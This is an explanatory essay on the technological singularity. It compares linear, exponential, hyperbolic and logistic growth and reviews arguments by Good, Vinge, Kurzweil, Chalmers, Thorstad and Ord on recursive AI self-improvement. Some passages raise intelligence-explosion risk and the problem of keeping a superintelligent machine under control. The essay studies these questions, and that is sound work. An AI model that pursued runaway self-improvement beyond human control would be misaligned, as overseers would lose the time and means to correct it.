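# Could a Technological Singularity in Information Technology Be Real, or Is It an Artefact of the Models?

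## What a technological singularity would mean for a growth curve

A technological singularity is a change in technology so fast and large that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. People mostly discuss it in connection with information technology, meaning machines that store, transmit and process information, including artificial intelligence (AI). Better computers help engineers design the next ones, so some writers expect progress to keep speeding up until people can no longer understand it. A few of the growth curves that researchers have fitted to technology reach infinity at a particular date.

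In *To the question of the limits of progress*, Irina Shestakova (2018) asked why infocommunications (roughly, information technology) should continue into a singularity rather than settle at "a constant, already achieved speed", as the current in an electrical circuit does soon after the circuit is switched on. The answer depends largely on what "speed" and "settle" mean, so the possible curves are a useful starting point.

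### Four courses a growing quantity can take

Suppose a measure of information technology, such as the computing power a dollar buys, is 1 today and will be 2 in ten years. Many curves pass through both points. Here are four simple ones.

| Year | Constant speed | Constant percentage growth | Shrinking doubling times | Levelling off at a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
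| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | no meaning | 7.4 |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | no meaning | 9.4 |

Linear growth, or growth at constant speed, adds the same amount every year, here 0.1. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, from 10% a year at the start to 2% by year 40.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, here about 7.2% a year, and therefore a constant doubling time. An exponential gets very large, but on its own it never reaches an infinite value at any date. Shestakova, like many other writers, overlooks this and treats a singularity as the result of extending an exponential trend far enough.

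The third column shows hyperbolic growth, following the formula 20/(20 − t), where t is the year. The first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and so on. Those times add up to twenty years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. After it, the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for computing power. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called superexponential, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind. Some superexponential curves, such as the "double exponential" favoured by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, stay finite at every date.

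In the last column, the speed of growth depends on both the current amount and the room left below a ceiling. This gives an S-shaped logistic curve, with growth that is almost exponential at first, fastest at half the ceiling (around year 27 here), and then increasingly slow. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg's survey from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the equation to knowledge. If the universe holds only a finite stock of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and the remaining ones become harder to find.

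At year 5 the four curves lie between 1.3 and 1.5, too close to tell apart given ordinary measurement error. By year 19 the hyperbolic value is about seven times the linear one.

Writers call the growth in both of the first two columns "steady", which causes a lot of confusion. Kurzweil (2005) captions a chart in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, "Linear growth is steady; exponential growth becomes explosive". But Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was describing exponential growth when he wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve". After sixty years in the table, linear growth has multiplied the starting value by 7 and exponential growth by 64.

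Shestakova defines the speed of progress as the number of events in an average person's social lifetime. A constant number of events per lifetime means exponential growth if each event is a doubling of computing power, but linear growth if each event adds a fixed amount. A technology that doubles every ten years is therefore progressing at a constant speed under the first definition of an event and accelerating under the second. Anyone who proposes that progress will enter a steady phase, without acceleration, has to say whether the absolute increase per year or the percentage growth rate will stay constant.

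### How the word came to be used of technology

The term comes from a conversation between two mathematicians, Ulam and von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death in 1957, mentions that they discussed accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These made it look as though humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The memoir gives the idea one sentence, with no date, curve or mechanism. The wording is Ulam's, although Kurzweil later presented it as a quotation from von Neumann. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves too wildly to have any limit, finite or infinite. Both men knew this, but the memoir does not develop the comparison.

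The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

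Good's argument gives a reason for each improvement to lead to another, but it doesn't determine the shape of the growth curve, which depends on how much each machine improves on the last and how long each round of improvement takes. If every round takes a year and doubles the machine's ability, growth is exponential. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic. If each improvement is much smaller than the last, the machines keep improving but their ability levels off.

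Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" in a paper for a 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He described it as a point "where our models must be discarded", and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he thought, progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

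Vinge also considered what might happen without a singularity. In this scenario, which roughly matches the last column of the table, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain the trend. The result would be some very powerful machines, a golden age, and an end to progress.

In a 2005 book, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He expected that growth rates would look almost vertical before the middle of the century but would "still be finite". The book's *Epilogue* (2005) rules out infinite levels of computation, memory or anything else measurable. When critics still took the word to imply infinity, Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*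 (2006) explained that the comparison was with the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) again calls the term a metaphor and keeps the date at around 2045.

### The mathematical sense and the historical sense

None of these four writers predicted that some quantity would become infinite. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and only one, "infinite progress", requires a quantity to become infinite. Few people, if any, consider that meaning plausible. Sandberg names the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception. In Tipler's theory, there is an infinite amount of information at the final collapse of the universe.

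Most of the other eight meanings fall into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One can occur without the others. For example, change might accelerate for a century and remain fairly predictable. Another of Sandberg's meanings is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind, because it puts the singularity at the midpoint of a logistic curve, when progress stops accelerating.

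A historical singularity doesn't need acceleration either. Sandberg describes a scenario from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below it. People notice little for a long time because they are bad at distinguishing between levels of ability below the human range. Then machine intelligence crosses that fairly narrow range, and everything seems to happen at once. The world could change drastically even though machine intelligence grew only linearly, as in the first column of the table.

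Disproving a finite-time singularity would therefore not disprove a technological one. Sandberg complains that the shared word "singularity" has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to use the word "singularity" loosely to describe the present. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Hassabis regarded the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the event. On 22 July Elon Musk announced that the singularity had arrived. In a podcast released three days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted this to mean that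 AI had reached the point of improving itself. A year earlier Altman had written more cautiously of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does some or all of the research that produces better AI.

In March, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AI with general human-level ability had effectively arrived, which is a different milestone from the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The same article quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying of the executives who had declared the singularity that "none of them has actually defined what they mean".

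That complaint is fair for most of them. The clearest exception came in October, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) uses the word to mean AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. He predicts that science as a whole will move faster in the coming years, which data could contradict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied a stricter standard to Altman's remark, and doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. Shivam reports that Russell doubted it because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

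### What would count as real, and what as an artefact

When a calculation gives infinity, scientists usually conclude that something has gone wrong. Shestakova makes this point but allows one exception, black holes, which first appeared as singularities in the equations of general relativity. Sandberg draws a milder conclusion, noting that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities. Physicists still use both theories because a singularity marks where a theory stops applying and doesn't undermine its successes elsewhere. On this view, a growth model should be judged mainly by how well it fits past and present growth, where it has no singularity, and much less by what it does at one future date.

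A finite-time singularity can therefore be said to describe something real if the curve fits over a large range of capability before something stops the growth. In the third column, if growth departs from the formula in year 12, the quantity has reached 2.5, against 2.3 for the exponential, so the hyperbola has added nothing useful. If the departure comes one week before year 20, the quantity has already grown a thousandfold, and its latest doubling took about a week. The formula would then have correctly predicted the acceleration, even though nothing became infinite. No natural threshold separates these cases, so "large" remains a judgement. The question matters for catastrophic risk because a curve of the second kind would leave institutions little time to notice and correct errors. That worry was one reason for the July 2026 statement in which more than 1,100 AI researchers asked governments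 to prepare ways of slowing development.

The singularity is a modelling artefact, on the other hand, if it vanishes when someone changes the equation, the measure or the data.

The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is one of its parameters, so fitting a hyperbola to a rising series will generally produce a date. That date means little unless the hyperbola also fits the same data better than an exponential and a logistic curve. The hyperbola could not outperform both curves using data from only the first ten years of the table.

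Changing the measure can change the shape of the curve. If we count doublings of computing power instead of computing power itself, the exponential column becomes a straight line, rising by one doubling per decade. The hyperbolic column still becomes infinite at year 20 when counted in doublings. A test marked out of 100 distorts growth in the other direction, because scores must eventually level off however the underlying ability changes.

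Even the range of years on a graph can make one date look special. Kurzweil speaks of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. A plot of the table's exponential up to year 60 seems to take off around year 40. On a plot extended to year 120, when the value is 4,096, the first sixty years look flat. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in The Technium, an online book in progress, arguing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one of Kurzweil's graphs in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

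As for data, Sandberg is most suspicious of curves drawn through lists of great turning points in history. Recent events are better recorded and seem more dramatic, and it is easy to unintentionally pick points that fit an expectation. A prior belief in some kind of singularity can also influence which model a researcher tries. But there is bias in the other direction too. Sandberg observes that economists' published growth models usually seem designed to avoid explosive growth, using equations that exclude it from the start.

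## Arguments from nature that acceleration must end

Shestakova expects a steady phase by analogy with nature, where many processes accelerate at first and later stop accelerating. Her examples include the ignition of an electrical discharge, a pendulum building up its swing and the growth of a population. Anyone who watches such a process only while it is accelerating naturally expects the acceleration to continue. To predict the end, the observer has to understand the mechanism, because the end can't be inferred from the curve so far.

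She also estimates when acceleration should end. In nature, she argues, it dies out within two or three τ, where τ (tau) is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to multiply by e, about 2.7. The faster something grows, the sooner it saturates. Information technology now changes many times within one lifetime, so its acceleration should end soon. Progress would then continue at the speed it had reached, which could be huge.

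Shestakova adds that no forecast of a singularity has come true, and remarks that this is why we still exist, since a singularity would probably destroy humanity. That record is weak evidence against a future singularity, because if a singularity would kill everyone, anyone still alive would find none in their past, however likely one had been.

### The circuit, and a curve that fits better

Her main example is an electrical circuit containing a coil. When someone switches it on, the coil opposes the change, and the current takes a while to build up. At time t the current is

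I = (V/R)(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where V is the voltage and R the resistance. After one τ the current reaches 63% of its final value, after two 86% and after three 95%, which is presumably where the estimate of two or three τ comes from.

Shestakova uses the current to represent the speed of progress. But the current rises fastest at the instant of switching on, then more and more slowly. It never grows exponentially; the exponential in the formula describes the shrinking gap between the current and its final value. So the circuit can't represent growth that feeds on itself and later stops. It also poorly illustrates an observer who can't foresee the end, because anyone with a meter could spot the slowdown in the first few readings and calculate where the current will settle.

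The meaning of τ also changes. In the circuit, τ is the time the remaining gap takes to shrink by a factor of 2.7, but in the account of progress it is the time the quantity itself takes to grow by that factor. A growth time alone does not show whether the quantity has a ceiling.

A logistic curve does start almost exponentially and then level off. If y₀ is today's level and K is the ceiling, the curve is

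y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1)e^(−t/τ))

The quantity reaches half its ceiling when the second term in the denominator equals 1, at t = τ·ln(K/y₀ − 1). The height of the ceiling therefore matters as much as τ. If the quantity would double every two years without a ceiling, τ is about 2.9 years, and the times are as follows.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Years to half the ceiling | The same time in multiples of τ |
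|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 1 million | 40 | 13.8 |
| 1 billion | 60 | 20.7 |

If growth counts as saturated once it reaches half its ceiling, the rule that saturation arrives within two or three τ holds only when the ceiling is between about 8 and 21 times today's level. The rule can fail badly, as it did for computer chips. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is growth by a factor of 33 million, or about 17 τ. Someone who applied the rule in 1972 would have expected growth to saturate by about 1981.

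The claim about the observer also holds for a logistic curve, where the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, a difference too small for ordinary measurements to detect. With a two-year doubling time, the curve reaches half its ceiling about 13 years later. An observer who can't see the ceiling also can't tell whether it is close, so forecasting that the acceleration will stop soon is hard, just as it is hard to forecast that it will never end.

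It also matters which quantity levels off. If the ceiling applies to the technology itself, progress stops when the technology reaches it. Shestakova wants the ceiling to apply to the speed of progress, so that improvements keep arriving at a constant rate. If that rate were a thousand times today's, a century's worth of change at the present pace would take about five weeks, and most people would call that a technological singularity even though nothing was accelerating any more. She avoids this outcome by expecting the final speed to be one people can tolerate. She bases that expectation on what she says about people and money, and nothing in the physics supports it.

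### Human limits on the pace of change

Shestakova expects several limits to slow progress without anyone deciding that it should. She estimates that people can absorb at most several new products a year. Firms develop products for profit, and a product replaced too soon never earns back its cost. Finally, an idea usually takes years or decades to reach the market, so investors have to be able to see that far ahead. As change speeds up, they can't plan as far ahead, and they stop investing.

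Some informal evidence suggests that the first brake operates. *What Singularity?*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which promotes advanced technology, discusses an essay by Alfred Nordmann. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. The Foresight Institute largely agreed with him about everyday life, but replied that technologies which have to reach consumers are the easiest to obstruct, and that computing, which had met no such opposition, had advanced tremendously. Both sides picked their own examples, but if they are even roughly right, the number of changes a person notices in a lifetime can fall while computing power keeps doubling.

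These limits on acceleration look even weaker when the users and researchers are machines. A person who types questions into an AI system has nothing to relearn when the operator replaces the model but keeps the same text box. A program that sends requests to the model has even less to adjust to, and a laboratory that uses its newest model for its own research has no customers who might tire of frequent changes. People's capacity to adapt would still limit whatever needs their approval or a change in their habits, such as medical treatment or the law.

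The profit brake depends on how a product's development cost compares with what it earns before something replaces it. Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop and sells for two years. It must earn $50 million a year to recover that cost. If machines cut the development cost to $50 million while the selling period falls to one year, it still needs to earn $50 million a year. But cheaper research doesn't reduce every cost. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars, as Thorstad notes, and no owner could recover that in a few weeks.

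Similarly, the planning horizon matters relative to the length of the project. An investor who can see two years ahead can sensibly pay for six months of machine research, but not for a power station that takes ten years to pay off. So all three brakes would slow construction, and anything people have to accept, far more than they would slow software. Later sections cover how much AI progress depends on construction.

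Shestakova makes an exception for military spending. Governments will spend heavily to counter a threat, whether real or invented by a military lobby, without asking whether they will get the money back. Much of military competition has moved into cyberspace, and military technology has driven advances in civilian technology before. She thinks budgets and short planning horizons limit even this spending.

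In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reports asking cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might block the development of human-level AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, because blocking it would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. This is thin evidence about what a government would do, but the same logic applies to rival companies. A company that fears losing its whole market may keep investing long after ordinary profit calculations stop justifying it.

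### Infinities in physics

Shestakova's other argument from science is that an infinite answer should be presumed to signal an error, with black holes as the one exception. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, rejects even that exception. Black holes are real, but he says physicists use the word "singularity" only as shorthand for an inner core that they don't yet understand. They expect a better theory than general relativity to remove the infinite density. His other example is the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled a nucleus as planets circle the sun. According to the physics of the time, the electrons should have radiated away their energy and crashed into the nucleus in far less than a second, at an infinitely short distance and with an infinitely strong attraction. Physicists concluded from this that the model was wrong,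 and over a few decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

Hut thinks predictions of a technological singularity are mistaken in the same way. Both of his example calculations produced a false infinity, but atoms don't collapse at all, whereas some stars do and leave behind something extraordinarily dense. The theory of the star was right about the runaway process and wrong only about its last stage. The presumption against infinities rules out that last stage in a growth forecast, but it can't settle whether runaway growth would happen, as it does in the star, or not, as in the atom.

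The presumption also does not apply to forecasts that contain no infinity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), though sceptical of a technological singularity, points out that many people who expect one argue only for exponential growth. Hut separately warns against extending an exponential beyond its range of validity. This is sound advice, but following it requires finding out where that range ends.

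### Whether each machine could design a better one

Chalmers offers a mechanism rather than an analogy. He uses Good's chain of machines, in which each machine designs a better one. Intelligence keeps rising along this chain only if each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

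If the thesis holds and every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes 100 times its starting value at the 49th generation. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail, with a gain of 10% leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains would raise intelligence by only about 21%. He thinks diminishing returns of this kind are perhaps the most serious obstacle built into the process.

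The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the same point as a formal objection, saying that a series of ever-smaller improvements approaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers replied that his argument defines every step as having at least a fixed minimum size. That answers the objection as McDermott put it, but a definition can't settle whether real machines could keep taking steps of that size.

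The word "proportionate" also assumes a scale. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* observes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale chosen. Chalmers accepts that any measure on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled so that the argument fails, so he restricts it to measures that match ordinary judgements of intelligence. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, he restates the argument using any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. For this version to work, gains in that ability must also lead to gains in others that people care about.

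His direct evidence for proportionality is brief. He suggests that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence.

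Chalmers separates all this from a "speed explosion", which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose machines need two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of their processors. Each doubling then takes half as much calendar time as the last, so growth is hyperbolic and speed becomes infinite after four years. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, draws the same distinction between speed and intelligence, and compares what the machines would experience with what human onlookers would. In this example the machines would experience a steady doubling every two years of their own time, while people outside would see a finite-time singularity. Since Shestakova measures progress in events per lifetime, her steady phase and a singularity could be the same process measured against different lifetimes.

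Chalmers doesn't expect the infinite version, because physical law would prevent it. He agrees with Shestakova about nature, remarking that most natural feedback loops lose momentum for lack of energy or some other resource. They differ over how high the limit is. He thinks the available energy would probably last for many generations of machines, and that the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit of what physics allows.

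Thorstad is willing to assume that machines will reach roughly human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that the singularity hypothesis requires fast growth to last until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Growth often fails to last, as it did with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Some models of the period projected that it would accelerate without limit, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth as sustained as the hypothesis requires is so unusual that Thorstad gives it a low probability from the outset and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

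He also has more specific doubts. Research draws on a limited stock of discoveries, the easy ones are made first, and replacing human researchers with machines doesn't add to the stock. One slow component can also hold up everything else. If engineers can't speed up a tenth of a computation, the whole runs at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Energy, money and the size of atoms also impose limits.

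Thorstad also cites a study by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because the study measured both with Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The other three tasks don't have this particular problem.

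Thorstad replies that Turing is a single point on the curve, from the very start of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still to be made. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer, so using him as an example confuses intelligence with design ability. It is also unclear that the machines Turing designed could design anything. These objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support, though they don't show that it is false. Thorstad himself allows that falling returns may pose little threat to research that goes only a short way beyond present knowledge. His doubts are about growth through many orders of magnitude.

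Thorstad's critics have mostly focused on that gap. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI replied to Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that standard economic models give hyperbolic growth even when ideas become much harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and economic output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that diminishing returns were only one of his several reasons for doubt and that he had never called them decisive. He added that he was writing about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, saw little difference between the two, since economists generally regard innovation as the main source of long-run growth. Barnett has the stronger argument, at least where the growth comes from machines doing research.

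Other commenters in the same discussion argued that bottlenecks are less rigid than they sound. A developer short of data can spend more computing power on generating it, or look for algorithms that need less. One commenter asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would ever satisfy Thorstad. A fair answer would be a run of AI generations in which each contributed measurably more to its successor than its predecessor had contributed to it, which researchers can look for before any explosion is complete.

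Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, split the hypothesis into a strong version and a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. A dispute followed over the supply of researchers. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept less talented ones, whereas it could copy its best machine researcher indefinitely with no loss of quality. A reader objected that the copies would all have the same blind spots, and the firm would lose the disagreements that science depends on. Both effects seem likely, and we can't tell from the argument alone which is larger.

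*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. Such a change needs far fewer rounds of improvement than Thorstad requires for the full hypothesis. If each generation improves a machine's ability by 10%, eight generations would more than double it. People would have sixteen years to adjust if each generation took two years, but only eight months if each took a month.

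## What the mathematics of self-reinforcing growth permits

In Good's chain of machines, progress speeds up if each machine is a bigger improvement than the last or arrives sooner. Most mathematical models combine these two effects in a single equation for continuous growth in technology. Such equations easily produce finite-time singularities, but they do not show how long each round of improvement takes.

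### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be a measure of technology, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it grows. The usual model is

dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the pace and r describes how strongly existing technology speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and the percentage rate falls. Linear growth is the case r = 0. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbola 20/(20 − t), for example, has r = 2 and k = 1/20.

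The date depends heavily on r. Here is what happens to a technology that starts out growing at 20% a year.

| r | Time each doubling takes | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | never |
| 1 | the same as the last | never |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter than the last | 500 |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter than the last | 50 |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter than the last | 10 |
| 2 | half as long as the last | 5 |

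The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through this family of curves and found that the singularity moves later as the exponent falls towards 1, and disappears only when it reaches 1. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn the same result into a bound. If capability always grows at least as fast as the formula with some r above 1, it becomes infinite no later than the formula's date.

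### The blow-up condition

Nothing obliges technology to follow a power of A. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore replaces kA^r with an unspecified function f(A) and asks how long the climb to infinity takes. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

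If the total is finite, A has a finite-time singularity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. f(A) must also stay positive as A grows, because progress would stop permanently at any level where it was zero.

If A starts at 1 and grows at the rate f(A) = A², it takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take one unit in total. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 units, so infinitely many doublings would take an infinite amount of time.

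A more surprising case is f(A) = A·log A, using the natural logarithm. Starting from 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The nth doubling takes ln((n + 1)/n), which shrinks towards zero, but the first N doublings together take ln(N + 1), which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. The solution is A = 2^(e^t), a double exponential, which passes a million at about time 3 and has 45 digits by time 5. If the logarithm is squared, so that f(A) = A·(log A)², there is a singularity at time 1.44.

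The power law conceals this kind of growth, because every version of it that beats an exponential also has a singularity.

Kurzweil preferred the A·log A form. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he argues by analogy with the internet. Doubling the number of users doubles the number of people served, but the network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size. Ord gets the same form by imagining a population of AI researchers who each benefit a little from the others' work. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of the logarithm.

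Kurzweil's other reason was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. This doesn't favour the double exponential. In the example above, A passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, before time 6. A finite world rules out both curves in the long run, which is little help in judging which one better describes the next few decades.

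Kurzweil also derives a double exponential by assuming that the resources spent on computing grow exponentially for reasons outside the model. Sandberg asks why those resources wouldn't depend on knowledge too, since better technology makes the economy richer. If they grew in proportion to knowledge, the equation would become the r = 2 case, which has a singularity. Kurzweil's conclusion that growth stays finite therefore depends on leaving out that feedback loop.

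A model with a singularity could be right about nearly everything that happens before the singularity without predicting much growth. In one of Ord's examples, A grows at the rate f(A) = e^A. Starting from zero, A becomes infinite at time 1, but it is only about 2.3 at time 0.9 and about 14 one millionth of a unit before the end.

### Feedback that comes in rounds

In a continuous equation, each improvement contributes to the next immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone stands too close to its loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps, each lasting as long as the sound takes to return to the microphone. Ord notes that this delay is about a tenth of a second at thirty metres, and we can usually ignore it. But AI developers may need months to train a model before it can help build another. Ord calls the length of one round of feedback the generation time.

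To see the effect, take dA/dt = A² again, starting from A = 1, but let the improvements arrive in rounds, one every 0.1 units of time. The first round adds 0.1 × 1², which brings A to 1.1. The next adds 0.1 × 1.1², which brings it to 1.221, and so on.

| Time | Continuous growth | Growth in rounds of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 1.2 | no meaning | 20 |
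| 1.4 | no meaning | 398 |
| 1.6 | no meaning | 26 million |

When the continuous curve becomes infinite, the stepped one has reached 6.1. Shortening the rounds to 0.01 raises this value to about 30. No fixed round length produces an infinite value, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

The hyperbola is still a good approximation as long as the time left before the supposed singularity is much longer than a round. With rounds of 0.01, the stepped value at time 0.8 is only 7% below the hyperbola. The growth that replaces the singularity is still very fast, since each later round roughly squares A.

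The table also shows why a falling doubling time is a poor sign of an approaching singularity. By time 1.6, A multiplies more than a thousandfold each round, so its average doubling time is less than a tenth of a round and shrinking towards zero. Ord recommends watching the generation time instead, which stays constant in this example.

Whether infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds shrink towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... eventually exceeds any number, so only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the rounds take half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, infinitely many fit into one year.

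By Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs in this setting if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and A eventually exceeds every finite level as the rounds continue. Both conditions are necessary. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If A never gets past some level, it stays finite however many rounds happen. Together the conditions are sufficient, because all the rounds are over by a finite date and A has passed every level by then.

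Meeting one requirement does not make up for failing the other. Ord contrasts a loop that multiplies A by 2^A in each round, with rounds lasting 1/n, and a loop that adds only 1/n to A, with rounds lasting 1/n^1.01. Only the second loop has a singularity, even though it looks slower. If both start at 1, then after four rounds, at about time 2, the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached about 3. The second becomes infinite at about time 100, but one unit of time earlier it is still only around 460.

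The theorem is correct, but it is a poor guide to which process anyone should worry about. It does show that if some minimum time must pass before a new machine can contribute to the next, as seems almost certain, a finite-time singularity in a continuous model is a modelling artefact. The acceleration leading up to it may still be real.

### Solomonoff's machines and Moravec's refinement

In the speed explosion that Chalmers described, successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. This meets both requirements of the theorem, because the times add up to four years and the speed keeps doubling. Ord uses the same simplified version of Solomonoff's idea.

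Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the annual spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

and the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. With only the human community at work, the cost of computing halves every four years. When the community has doubled, it halves every two. Solving for c gives

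dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

Once c is large, the c² term makes this the r = 2 case, so c becomes infinite at any level of spending above zero. An R of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff put the "infinity point" at 4.62 years for that level of spending, 11.11 years for a tenth of it and 21.51 years for a hundredth, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 delays the date by only about 17 years.

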